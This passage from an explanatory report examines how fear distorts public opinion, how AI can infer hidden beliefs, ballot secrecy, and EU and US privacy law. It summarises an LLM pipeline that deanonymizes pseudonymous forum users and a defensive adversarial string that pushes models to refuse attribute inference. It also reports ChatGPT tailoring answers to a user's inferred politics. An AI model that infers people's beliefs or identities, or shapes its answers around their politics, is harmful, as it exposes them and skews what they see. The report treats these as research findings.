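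A council or company might also use software to estimate opinion by classifying posts. Even if the software classified every post correctly, the estimate could be wrong because the people who post may not represent the public. If the council published the result, supporters of closure would read that they were in the minority, and some would go quiet. In Kuran's terms, they would expect a smaller share of people to side with them, so fewer would reach the threshold at which they speak up.

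Researchers can also ask a language model to answer a survey as a particular kind of person, such as a 45-year-old nurse in a coal town. If most real nurses in such towns publicly defend the plant, the simulated nurse will probably defend it too. The simulation could also leave out refusals, which are a sign that the remaining answers might not represent everyone. In Kazakhstan, roughly 30% of people refused to answer. A model told to choose between "justified" and "not justified" would usually pick one, so the results would look complete.

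Chatbots that adapt to a user's politics could also distort opinion. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* tested for such adaptation with three ChatGPT accounts. The researchers gave ChatGPT four views typical of Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers for the Republican persona mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and answers for the Democratic persona mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Answers given without a persona were closest to those for one version of the Democratic persona.

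This is a small test with stereotyped personas, and the stated views made each persona's party easy to guess. It shows that ChatGPT could use inferred politics in later answers, but not that it could detect views a person was hiding. Such answers could make people more or less likely to stay silent. If people on both sides get answers that make their own views seem common, they may speak more freely while misjudging how many people disagree. But if the nurse also pretends to the chatbot that she wants the plant to stay open, it may give her arguments for that position and make her real view seem rarer.

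### Could inference reveal what people hide?

If software can infer beliefs that people don't state, it might also correct the distorted picture of public opinion. A council could estimate how many residents privately want the plant closed. The governments Kuran describes might have foreseen the revolutions against them.

Software trained on public statements may predict what people say rather than what they believe. Suppose 100 nurses look identical in the data, and 60 of them privately want the plant closed. Forty of those 60 publicly say it should stay open, so only 20 nurses openly support closure. A model trained on these statements could predict "keep it open" for all 100. Its predictions would match 80% of the nurses' public statements but only 40% of their private preferences, and testing it only against the public statements would not reveal the difference.

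The accuracy figures for party inference have a similar weakness. Lee and colleagues took their party labels from what people had said in public, so the scores measure how well the inferences matched public positions. The survey answers in Pagan and colleagues' test are probably closer to private preferences, but the model had little success inferring party.

A model trained on public statements could still reveal hidden opinions if similar people elsewhere speak freely. Nurses in towns without a coal plant have little reason to hide their views on coal. If the nurses there who join asthma forums and give to environmental charities usually want plants closed, the model could infer that a nurse with the same habits who stays quiet in a coal town wants the same. This is probably the best argument for using inference to uncover hidden opinion, but it assumes that the same habits go with the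 same private views in both places. A nurse whose brother works at the plant may really be more sympathetic to it than a nurse in another town, in which case the model would overestimate hidden support for closure.

Estimates for a whole population are easier than estimates for individuals, because known errors can be subtracted. If software labels a share *f* of residents as supporters of closure and is right with probability *a* about both supporters and opponents, the true share is

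p = (f − (1 − a)) ÷ (2a − 1)

If the software labels 54% of residents as supporters and is right 70% of the time, true support is 60%. Software too unreliable to judge the nurse could therefore still give a good estimate for the town. But the estimate depends heavily on the accuracy rate, *a*. If the software is right only 60% of the time, true support is 70%, and if it is right 80% of the time, true support is 57%. Measuring *a* requires a sample of people whose private preferences are known, and people with more to hide are less likely to answer a pollster honestly.

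Karpa's review of research on autocracies describes a further problem for governments that rely on fear. Censorship and manipulated elections leave them ignorant of what their citizens really think. Surveillance can help them identify opponents, but it also frightens people into silence, which leaves less honest material to analyse. If citizens learned that software was estimating their loyalty from their likes, many would start liking pro-government pages, and patterns in their likes would no longer reveal their private views.

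Publishing an estimate of hidden opinion could change what people say. If the nurse read an estimate that 60% of the town privately agreed with her, and believed it, she might speak at the next meeting. She might do the same if the estimate were wrong, expecting allies she didn't have.

A referendum held by secret ballot would be a fair test of whether a model estimates public opinion better than a simple count of public posts. Before the vote, researchers could record both measures for each district, then check which came closer to the result. They would need to compare many districts, because a single close match could be luck. They would also have to allow for turnout, since the people who vote differ from the people whose data the model used.

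## How would a distorted picture affect elections, policy and group decisions?

A distorted picture of opinion does most harm to decisions that people make in the open. In a secret ballot, people can vote for views they would never state in public, but petitions, public hearings and shows of hands count only the views people are willing to express openly. Most research on these decisions is about people being observed, and very little is about their beliefs being inferred.

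### Doubts about the secret ballot

The nurse who defended the coal plant at the town meeting could still vote to close it in a referendum, and her brother couldn't check how she voted. Before states adopted the secret ballot, Americans voted in ways that others could see, which made bribery and intimidation easier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Election Policy Fundamentals*, Massachusetts and the city of Louisville, Kentucky, were the first to adopt the secret ballot, in 1888. Thirty-eight states had it by the end of the nineteenth century, and every state had it by the middle of the twentieth.

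A secret ballot protects only the choice among the options on it. If the town's meetings and polls suggest that 43% of people want the plant closed, the parties might not put up a candidate who promises to close it, and the council might never call a referendum. The 60% who privately want closure would then have no way to vote for it.

Voters also have to believe that their ballots are secret. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty and colleagues, 2019) analysed a December 2010 survey of 2,876 American adults, about 12% of whom said their votes were not secret. In the same survey, 36% thought it would not be difficult for politicians, union officials or employers to find out how someone had voted. In an earlier survey, reported in *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2012), 25% doubted that their votes were secret. Social influences seemed to affect doubters' votes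 more than other people's, though doubters may differ from others in ways the analysis did not account for.

Some voters know which candidate their employer hopes they support. YouGov estimated that bosses had explicitly told 3.2 million American workers how to vote and had made their preferred candidate clear in other ways to another 17.6 million.

Doubts about ballot secrecy keep some people from voting. For *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* (2011), Gerber, Huber and colleagues worked with Connecticut's Secretary of State to send 16,556 letters to randomly chosen registered voters before the November 2010 election. Some letters explained that nobody could match a ballot to a name. Others said that poll workers may not ask people how they voted and that campaigners must stay out of polling places, and a third version combined the two messages. For comparison, some letters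 left out secrecy or appealed to civic duty. The researchers then checked state records to see who had voted.

The secrecy letters raised turnout by between 2.8 and 4.1 points among people who had registered since the 2004 election but had never voted. Without a letter, 17.0% of this group voted. Letters that didn't mention secrecy had no significant effect, so the official envelope can't explain the gain. Among people who had voted before, 62.6% voted without a letter, and the secrecy letters made no clear difference. In a later experiment, Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2014, *Ballot secrecy concerns and voter mobilization*) again found that information about secrecy could raise turnout among registered people who had never voted.

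Three points is a large increase in turnout for one letter. But one of the successful letters promised only that voters wouldn't be intimidated at the polling place, so some of these people may have feared an awkward encounter more than having their vote discovered. Turnout records also don't show whom the new voters supported. If people who doubt ballot secrecy stay home at the same rate on both sides, their absence doesn't change who wins.

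A field experiment by Karpowitz and others, which Dowling and colleagues describe, suggests that privacy at the polls may matter more to voters in the local political minority. Changing polling places to give voters more privacy made them more confident that their votes were secret, and most of that effect occurred in this group. If members of the minority also stay away from the polls more often, local majorities will look larger than they are.

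Fear may matter more where voting really is public, as in the Iowa caucuses. Gerber and colleagues cite a study by Grose and Russell in which some people were told before a caucus that their vote would not be secret. Their turnout was about 22 percentage points lower than that of people told only that friends and neighbours would be there. The comparison involved just 232 people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

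### Predicting a vote and finding it out

Language models can predict some political choices without access to ballots. The models in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) reproduced key features of real election results from voters' demographic profiles, although the method doesn't infer any individual's vote. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2026) tested predictions about individuals, using models adapted with Brazilians' choices among policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. These models predicted individuals' other choices better than a rule that assumed people always back the proposals of the candidate closest to their stated politics.

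Suppose the plant's owner has software that studies the nurse's posts and purchases and estimates an 80% chance that she will vote for closure. Because the ballot is secret, that estimate stays the same whichever way she votes. Even if the software is accurate, she gains nothing by voting against her real view, and someone who wanted to buy her vote still couldn't tell whether she had kept the bargain.

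The nurse's decision whether to vote is less safe than her choice on the ballot. In almost every American state, anyone can look up who voted, though not how. An owner who knows that she voted, and thinks she probably favours closure, can hold that presumed vote against her. If she stays at home, he has no vote to hold against her. Officials could truthfully say, as in the Connecticut letters, that nobody could match a ballot to a name, but they could not promise that nobody would guess how she voted. Prediction could therefore reduce turnout among people with unpopular views even while the ballot stays secret.

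Election results themselves occasionally reveal votes. If all ten people who voted in person in a precinct chose Donald Trump, anyone can find their names in the public voter file and know how they voted. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, give a formula for the number of voters whose choice would be exposed in this way:

expected number exposed = N × (w₁ᴺ + w₂ᴺ + …)

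Here N is the number of voters whose results officials report together, and each w is the chance that one of those voters supports a given candidate. If the two candidates have 70% and 30% support, reporting results for a group of five would reveal the votes of 0.85 people on average, and for a group of 22, fewer than 0.01.

Kuriwaki and colleagues applied this idea to the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where nearly 2.1 million people voted. The county's usual reports, by precinct and voting method, could reveal at least one choice for 0.05% of voters. Publishing every anonymous ballot would raise that to 0.17%, or 3,492 people. Of those, 86% had used rare types of ballot that officials could report in larger groups. Including voters with a choice that could be inferred with 95% probability, instead of certainty, raises the number only to 3,829. Software can make weaker guesses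 about far more people from their posts.

Georgia has a more serious problem. ABC News' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a flaw in the state's voting equipment that researchers disclosed in 2022. Princeton researcher Max Springer gave their work to a publicly available AI assistant and used it, along with some public records, to match most ballots to voters in the counties he examined. The flaw doesn't let anyone change votes. A software update fixes it, but some states have not installed it, Springer notes in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*. On November 13, 2026, campaigners sued to stop the spread of the traceable records, according to the Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026).

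This is a leak, since the records contain the votes themselves. It threatens honest voting more than prediction does, because a nurse who expects her ballot to become public can protect herself by voting differently. AI adds to the danger by doing technical work that used to require an expert. A Georgia election official told the Associated Press that campaigns would probably find it cheaper to contact more voters who fit a profile than to trace individual ballots. That may be true, but it doesn't protect a worker whose employer wants to know how she voted.

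### Policy between elections

Between elections, a council can gauge public opinion through polls, petitions, protests and comments on proposals. A pollster can promise confidentiality, but petitions and comments usually carry names, and anyone can photograph a protest. Fear is therefore likely to distort petitions, comments and protests more than polls. People also use those three to show how strongly they feel, so a council that heard from few supporters of closure might conclude that most of them hardly cared.

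Such distortions affect policy only if officials respond to what they hear. In a 1983 article, the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared American opinion polls from 1935 to 1979 with later changes in policy. When policy changed after a shift in opinion, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Large shifts in opinion were more closely linked to policy than small ones.

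Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page reached a gloomier conclusion in 2014, after studying 1,779 policy questions. They found that the average citizen's views had almost no independent effect on policy once they accounted for the wishes of affluent Americans and organised interest groups. But average and affluent citizens agreed on most of the questions, which makes their influence hard to separate. If Gilens and Page are right, hiding what ordinary people think would change national policy less than one might expect.

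Both studies relied on polls, so neither shows what officials would have done had they known people's private preferences. A distortion is more likely to affect a decision when it changes which side appears to have a majority. Reducing apparent support for closing the plant from 60% to 43% could change the council's decision, but reducing it from 90% to 80% probably wouldn't.

AI might improve the council's information. In the Brazilian study, adding a language model's predictions to a random sample of participants gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. That helps when a sample is too small. But if the participants had misstated their views, the model would have learned the misstatements and repeated them in its predictions for everyone else.

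### Visible behaviour and hidden values

Officials also learn from what people do, such as whether they obey a law or give to a cause. *Image versus Information* (Ali and Bénabou, 2020) models a policymaker who can make people's behaviour more or less visible to their fellow citizens. Visibility encourages behaviour that others approve of, but makes it harder for the policymaker to learn what people really value.

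In the model, each person decides how much to contribute to a public good, such as cleaner air. People contribute more if they are public-spirited, if they think the good is worthwhile and if they care about looking good to others. The policymaker sees the average contribution and then decides how much to invest herself, or what law to pass. In the version where people simply differ in their values, the average contribution is

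average contribution = v + θ + β × μ

where v is average public spirit, θ is the average value that people place on the good, μ is how much they care about their image, and β is the strength of the image incentive, which grows with visibility. The policymaker knows v and β but not θ, which she needs to set a good policy. She doesn't know μ exactly either, so she subtracts her best guess of the part that comes from image. Her estimate of θ is then wrong by

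error = β × (μ − the value of μ she expected)

Suppose v is 2 and θ is 5. The policymaker expects μ to be 3, but it is really 4, perhaps because social media has made people more anxious about their reputations. A sensible policymaker knows she might be wrong about μ, so she gives some weight to other evidence, such as polls. The last column shows how much weight she should put on behaviour if her other evidence about θ and her guess about μ each have a variance of 1.

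| Strength of image incentive (β) | Average contribution | Estimate of θ from behaviour (truth: 5) | Weight on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 5.5 | 80% |
| 2 | 15 | 7 | 20% |

Strong visibility more than doubles contributions in this example, but makes them a poor guide to what people want. Another drawback is that contributions now rise and fall with people's anxiety about their image as well as with the value of the cause. Ali and Bénabou find that the policymaker should still allow some visibility, but less than if she could observe how much people care about their image (μ).

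The best amount of privacy depends on how quickly values change. If they hardly change, the policymaker already knows roughly what people want and learns little from their behaviour. If they may have shifted a lot since she last found out, she has much more to learn, and distorted behaviour leads her into bigger mistakes. Ali and Bénabou therefore conclude that a fast-changing society should generally have more privacy than a static one. However, a moderate increase in uncertainty about how much people care about their image can sometimes make more visibility the better choice.

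Ali and Bénabou consider laws that follow social norms, such as those on same-sex marriage and cannabis. If people hide their behaviour for fear of stigma, legislators and judges will think society still disapproves of it, and the law will lag far behind people's values.

Ali and Bénabou's model is theoretical, and they didn't test it on data. It concerns what citizens know about one another, and they deliberately set aside governments and companies that misuse personal data. The model is also about observation, but it can be extended to inference. In the model, a good deed improves someone's reputation because others can't see her motives and have to judge them by what she does. If everyone had an accurate software estimate of how public-spirited she was, a single deed would tell them less, and she would have less reason to perform for them. Behaviour would then become a better guide to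 values, for the same reason that hiding a belief becomes pointless when others can guess it. But this works only if the software relies on other information about her. If it based its estimate partly on such deeds, she would have a new reason to perform.

### Eleven people and a leaking pond

Small groups can lose information in a similar way. Suppose eleven members of a town committee vote in secret on whether the coal plant's ash pond is leaking. Each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will then be right 75% of the time, which is the usual argument for asking a group instead of one person.

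Now suppose the eleven committee members vote by a show of hands, and six of them wait to see how the other five vote and then copy the majority. The committee will be right only 68% of the time, the same as if only those five had voted. The copying also makes the result look more certain than it is. If the five split three to two, the final vote is nine to two. If a leak seemed as likely as not beforehand, a nine-to-two vote by eleven independent voters would be right about 94% of the time, but this one is right only 60% of the time.

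Fear does more damage when it pushes votes in one direction. Suppose the plant's owner is in the room, and half of the members who think the pond is leaking vote that it isn't. If the pond is sound, the committee will be right 99% of the time. If it is leaking, each member has a 30% chance of voting that it is, and the committee will be right 8% of the time. A chair who knew how many members were hiding their view could treat three votes for a leak as enough to conclude that there is one. The committee would then be right 69% of the time when the pond is leaking and 62% when it is sound. That is still worse than a secret vote, and the chair would probably not know how many were hiding their view.

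Committees don't always conform. In their review of theoretical work on experts, judges and committees, Ali and Bénabou report that members who are unsure of their ability tend to say what their superiors or senior colleagues expect, while members who know they are good may overreact to their own information and depart from precedent to prove it. Making individual votes visible could therefore produce too much agreement in one committee and too much showing off in another.

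### Surveillance and social change

In *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), Penney, the legal scholar who studied Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden disclosures, and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, say they think the damage would last for generations. They expect AI surveillance to detect even minor offences, link them to a person's official record and alert the authorities immediately.

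Penney and Schneier's two main examples of social change are same-sex relationships and the recreational use of marijuana. Most people once considered both immoral, and both were illegal. Over decades they became morally acceptable while still illegal, and then they became legal. Penney and Schneier argue that this could happen only because a counterculture was able to experiment and show others that morality could change. If surveillance deters such experiments in public and in private, they write, "social progress becomes impossible".

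The order of events mostly fits. In *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, the Supreme Court noted that many states had condemned same-sex intimacy as immoral well into the twentieth century. Couples later began to live more openly, public attitudes shifted, and the law followed. Gallup found that 12% of Americans favoured legalising marijuana in 1969 and that a majority did by 2013. Voters in Colorado and Washington legalised recreational use by secret ballot in 2012, so supporters didn't have to admit their view to anyone.

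But both changes happened despite a lot of policing. Police raided gay bars for decades, and a 1969 raid on the Stonewall Inn in New York set off riots that helped turn a small movement into a large one. American police were still making more than 800,000 marijuana arrests a year in the late 2000s. "Impossible" is therefore too strong a claim about the kind of enforcement that existed then. Penney and Schneier could reply that the police caught only a small share of the people who broke these laws, whereas AI could catch most of them. Past cases can't settle that point, because no society has yet enforced its laws so completely.

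The history also suggests that openness played a part. Same-sex couples changed minds partly by letting other people see their lives. They needed privacy at first, and later the freedom to give it up when they chose. Attribute inference threatens that choice more than ordinary surveillance does. A young man whose relatives can infer that he is gay can no longer choose when to tell them, even if he has never had a relationship that anyone could observe.

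Penney and Schneier also picked two changes that succeeded and that many people now welcome. Their list would leave out movements that surveillance stopped early, which would make the problem worse than their examples suggest. But social change can also mean less tolerance. Ali and Bénabou note that people once accepted open racism, sexism and domestic violence as normal, and came to despise them within ten or twenty years. Exposure probably helped cause that change, and in those cases privacy protected people who were doing harm.

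### The case for openness

People tend to behave better when others can see them. Ali and Bénabou cite evidence that people who are observed give more to charity, are more likely to vote, donate blood or save energy, and lie, cheat and pollute less. Observed people also make fewer offensive jokes. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner went much further in 1978, arguing that the economic case for legally protecting discreditable private facts was no better than the case for permitting fraud in the sale of goods.

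Open scrutiny can also restrain prejudice. The students in Braghieri's experiments gave more socially acceptable answers when classmates might see them. Someone who keeps a racist opinion to himself may still hold it, but his colleagues don't have to hear it, and others may be less likely to think it normal. This makes the picture of public opinion less accurate but leaves some people better off. Whether the result is good overall depends on which views the pressure discourages, since it could silence a bigot in one town and the nurse in another.

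Corruption is an easier case because the people under scrutiny hold power. Kuriwaki and colleagues describe an experiment during Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, in which researchers told some polling station managers that someone would photograph and publish their vote tallies. Those managers manipulated the counts substantially less. In Venezuela's 2024 presidential election, the electoral board declared that the incumbent had won with 52% of the vote but withheld the results from individual polling stations, which showed that he had lost. Venezuelans had voted according to their private preferences, and only open reporting could have stopped officials from misstating them.

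Some philosophers have argued that votes should be public. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that citizens hold the vote in trust for the public, so they should cast it where the public can see and criticise them. Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the idea in 1990, arguing that people who might have to defend their vote would think more about the common good. Harry (2006), in *Secret Ballots*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, doubts that voters have a right to secrecy, but he accepts the practical argument that secrecy stops vote buyers from knowing how people voted.

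Open voting would improve decisions if public pressure pushed people towards fairness. In the coal town, the pressure on the nurse comes from her brother and from an employer who wants to keep the plant open, and neither asks her to consider the common good. Mill accepted that secrecy could be right where powerful people would coerce voters. YouGov's estimate of how many workers know which candidate their boss prefers suggests that this exception could apply to many people.

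### Rulers who frighten people

A ruler who doesn't care about citizens' privacy still has reason to want some of them to speak honestly. Ali and Bénabou's model allows for a ruler who dislikes something most people approve of, such as political opposition, and she too learns less from people's behaviour as the pressure on them grows. If everyone attends a parade because the neighbours would notice an absence, she learns very little about their loyalty from attendance. In Kuran's account, the Shah's government did not know how much of its support would vanish after a small shock.

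Rulers can reduce this problem by learning what people think in other ways. In Ali and Bénabou's model, a policymaker with better information of her own relies less on people's behaviour and so makes that behaviour more visible. A ruler who trusted software to reveal citizens' real opinions might likewise decide that she no longer needed honest elections, petitions or a critical press to warn her of discontent, and she would have less reason to tolerate them.

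A ruler who trusts AI to infer her people's private beliefs could be misled. Software that had learned from frightened people's public statements would tend to repeat them, so she might tighten control without noticing that discontent was growing. Accurate software would be more dangerous for her opponents, because she could find out how many people disagreed with her, and perhaps who they were, without letting any of them say so.

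## Which laws and tools could protect honest expression?

A town that wanted the nurse to speak honestly could try to stop software from guessing her view of the coal plant, stop the plant's owner from acting on the guess, or reduce her fear. It could also find a way to learn what residents want without relying on those who dare to speak. European law mostly targets the guess and its use, while American law covers much less of both. Researchers have measured how well some tools block guesses, but not whether having these tools makes people speak more freely.

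### Inferred beliefs in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally bars organisations from processing personal data that reveals political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, health or sexual orientation. Exceptions include cases where people have given explicit consent or have clearly made the information public themselves.

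In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on processing sensitive data also covers data that reveals sensitive information indirectly. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. A man who names another man as his spouse reveals his sexual orientation without stating it, so the court treated publishing such details as processing sensitive data. According to Wiggin, a law firm, the opposite reading would have protected some kinds of sensitive data better than others.

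In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company wasn't looking for it. This helps people whom software mislabels.

The ruling is hard to apply literally, however. Lee and colleagues' models could often guess a person's party from arguments about religion or health. If data counts as sensitive whenever a capable model could infer a belief from it, most of what people write is sensitive, and no company could get explicit consent for all of it. The category would also grow as models improve.

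In November 2025 a draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, leaked with a much narrower rule. PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the draft would have given extra protection only to data that "directly reveals" a sensitive trait, and excluded anything worked out through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction". According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, the law now protects a political opinion inferred from someone's browsing history, but the draft would have covered only explicit statements such as "I am Muslim".

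The European Commission dropped this change before publishing the proposal. The chair of the EU's board of data protection authorities was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). The published version adds an exception for sensitive data that ends up in AI training sets. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, argues that this would weaken protection for inferred data too. A model trained on such data can learn which habits go with which beliefs, even though the training doesn't label the nurse.

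The proposal is not yet law. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It keeps the current definition of personal data and allows sensitive data in AI training with safeguards, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian privacy group noyb objects that the governments' text would make it generally lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI". The separate ban on processing sensitive data would remain, with the new exception. The European Parliament has not yet agreed on a position, and its talks have stalled over a split in the largest party group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 article from Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main business federation.

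Even the current rule is hard to enforce when an AI guesses someone's beliefs. An employer who pastes a job applicant's posts into a chatbot and asks it to guess her politics has probably broken the law, but she is unlikely to find out.

### Faces and political adverts

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use biometric data, such as face images, to sort individuals by inferred race, political opinions, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation. A company could not lawfully sell a tool like Wang and Kosinski's face classifier there for that purpose. The ban exempts some police uses and the labelling of lawfully acquired datasets.

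The AI Act's ban also leaves out text. The Commission's guidelines on a related ban, on emotion recognition at work and in schools, treat the way someone types as biometric but not what they write. By the same reasoning, software that infers religion from posts, purchases or likes falls outside the AI Act's ban, so only the GDPR restricts it.

EU rules on political advertising, which took effect in October 2025, limit how campaigns can use guesses about people's beliefs. An online political advert can target people using their personal data only if they supplied the data themselves and separately agreed to its use for political advertising. Campaigns can't use profiles built on sensitive data at all. If a firm scored European voters on abortion or gun control, as some American firms do with voters there, campaigns could not use those scores to target online adverts. Google and Meta responded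 to the rules by ending political advertising in the EU, which also deprived small parties of a cheap way to reach voters. The rules don't apply to employers or police.

### American rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on the state and on who holds the data. California treats inferences about a person as personal information. Its list of sensitive information includes religious beliefs, union membership and sexual orientation but not political opinions. Residents can tell a business to limit its use of sensitive information only if the business uses it to try to infer things about them.

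Colorado's privacy law generally requires a business to get consent before it processes inferences used to indicate someone's religion, health or sexual orientation. This avoids the difficulty in the European ruling, because a car forum's comments stay ordinary data until someone uses them to infer such traits about the commenters. But Colorado's law leaves out political opinions too, and it doesn't protect people as employees or job applicants, so it wouldn't help the nurse against her boss.

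Some employment laws could help a worker by restricting what her employer does with an AI's guess about her beliefs. California forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, however the employers learn about those activities. If she were fired, she would still have to prove why.

These privacy laws regulate businesses, not federal agencies, which can buy data from brokers even when they would need a warrant to collect it themselves. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have stopped many such purchases. The House of Representatives passed it in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In 2025, Montana restricted such purchases by its state and local agencies.

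The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which two senators introduced in July 2025, would extend protection to inferred information. It was still a proposal in June 2026, when Ogbogu praised it in an essay as a necessary step. Ogbogu considers it too weak, however, because a model can infer a trait on demand without storing a record that someone could inspect or delete. Ogbogu proposes requiring companies to audit what their models can infer and publish the results.

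In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that Congress bar law enforcement agencies that receive federal money from using AI to analyse the sentiment of whole populations' online speech. Both parties might have reasons to support the ban, because foreign students are not the only people who have been monitored. In 2021 the US Postal Service used AI tools to track posts on Parler and Telegram about anti-lockdown protests. But the ban might miss "Catch and Revoke", the visa programme that frightened the union members, because the State Department, which runs it, is not mainly a law enforcement agency.

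### Rewriting what people post

People can also make their traits harder to guess by changing a text before they post it. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, tested a program that does this in rounds. One model guesses the writer's traits and explains its reasoning, the program finds the words that most influenced the guess, and a model rewrites those parts. This cut GPT-4o's accuracy across eight traits from 71% to about 27% on one set of invented comments, and from 71% to between 34% and 41% on another. A language model scored the new texts 81 to 87 out of 100 for keeping their meaning and reading well.

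The same team tried adding a string of text to the unchanged comment to steer a model towards refusing to answer. The program finds the string by trial and error, keeping random changes that make "I cannot" a more likely reply. Accuracy on open models fell below 7%. But the search requires access to the model's word probabilities, so the team did not test it on GPT-4o or Gemini. An employer could also delete a strange string at the end of a post.

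Rewriting a post to remove clues about its writer can also remove its point. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that first identifies the writer's purpose, such as sharing an experience, and removes only the clues that don't serve it. On Reddit-style texts, it cut correct guesses about the writer from 65% to 35%, about as much as an older rewriting method did. It scored 0.956 out of 1 for preserving meaning, against 0.833 for the older method. On a second dataset, it again preserved more meaning than the older method but blocked fewer guesses.

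The averages hide large differences between traits:

| Trait | Correct guesses, original text | After Shen and colleagues' rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 59% | 10% |
| Place of birth | 55% | 10% |
| Occupation | 57% | 20% |
| Relationship status | 76% | 34% |
| Education | 77% | 54% |
| Age | 50% | 40% |
| Gender | 89% | 73% |
| Income | 74% | 75% |

A program can hide someone's city by deleting a tram stop from their text, but income is harder to hide because it shows in many small choices. Neither study tested political party, religion or sexual orientation. Party is probably more like gender or income than location, since it has few possible answers and clues to it appear throughout a person's writing.

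Combining guesses from many posts also undoes some of the protection that rewriting gives. Suppose rewriting lowers the accuracy of guessing a person's party from a single post from 60% to 55%. If the mistakes were unrelated, the majority of 25 guesses would still be right 69% of the time, and the majority of 101 would be right 84% of the time. Real accuracy would be lower because the mistakes are related, but someone with ten years of posts can't count on a small drop in accuracy per post to hide their party. Rewriting also doesn't hide likes, purchases or posts that other people have already copied.

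These tools suit someone who wants to discuss asthma without revealing her politics. Rewriting can't hide the nurse's view if she wants to tell the town that the plant should close, because her message has to state it.

### Do pseudonyms still work?

People can express unpopular opinions without revealing their names, but AI has weakened this protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) reported that an AI agent with internet access identified users of Hacker News, a technology forum, from their pseudonymous profiles and comments, a task that would take a human investigator hours.

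The team also built a pipeline for matching accounts between two large sets. A language model extracts identifying details from each account's writing, a search finds accounts with similar details, and a model then checks the best candidates to reject false matches. The pipeline linked users across Reddit's film communities, and the earlier and later halves of individual users' Reddit histories. In the best case, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none.

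Two halves of one person's history probably resemble each other more than a public account resembles a secret one that its owner carefully keeps separate. Someone who uses a pseudonym once, for one subject, gives the software little data. The results therefore apply most to people who have chatted under the same pseudonym for years, many of whom never thought they were hiding.

For people who post under a pseudonym, being linked to their real name is worse than attribute inference, because it gives an employer their own words and not just an estimate of their views. It also exposes posts they wrote when they thought the pseudonym was safe.

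### Asking and voting in private

A council can reduce its dependence on public speech by asking people in ways that give them cover. One method, randomised response, builds doubt into each answer. Every respondent secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads say "yes" whatever they think, and those who get tails tell the truth. If 60% of the town wants the plant closed, about 80% will say yes, and the pollster can recover the true figure:

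share in favour = 2 × share saying yes − 1

The plant's owner learns little from the nurse's "yes", which raises his estimate of the chance that she favours closure from 60% to 75%. To be as precise as a direct question, the method needs about 2.7 times as many respondents. The correction works as it does for software that labels residents with a known error rate, except that here the pollster chose the error rate and doesn't have to measure it.

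Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) checked indirect survey methods against the official result of a 2011 Mississippi referendum on an anti-abortion amendment. Direct questions underestimated the vote against the amendment, and randomised response came closest to the actual vote.

The coin protects only the answer to that question. If the survey also records the nurse's age, job, street and opinions on ten other subjects, software could estimate her view without that answer. Open-ended answers are riskier. Lermen and colleagues also identified people who had taken part in research interviews with an AI. Pollsters who want honest answers should collect fewer background details and avoid publishing open-ended answers in full.

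Groups can also deliberate without attaching names to views. Taiwan's government has consulted the public through Polis, an online tool where participants vote on each other's short statements but cannot reply, so they can't argue there and there is less prose to analyse. But publishing each participant's full set of votes could identify them, just as researchers identified some Netflix users from film ratings released without names. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens discusses an issue face to face, then fills in a confidential questionnaire. The nurse might still say at her table that the plant should stay open, then write on the questionnaire that it should close.

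A secret referendum gives the council the most reliable answer, but someone has to call one. All these methods protect the decision even if people remain afraid to speak openly, whether they fear being watched or having their beliefs inferred.

### Which protection stops whom

How much each protection helps depends on who people fear will infer their beliefs. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely private activity, so a father who asks a chatbot whether his daughter has lost her faith doesn't break data protection law. The GDPR doesn't cover national security either, and police follow a separate EU law with wider exceptions.

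| Protection | What it interrupts | Against an employer | Against the state | Against a relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The inference and its use | Strong on paper, hard to enforce | Partial; excludes national security | None |
| AI Act ban | Inference from faces or voices | Good, but not for text | Partial; exempts some police uses | Only stops the sale of such tools |
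| Colorado's inference rule | The inference and its use | None for staff or applicants | None | None |
| Rewriting posts | The inference | Partial | Weak if it holds other records | Weak; relatives know too much |
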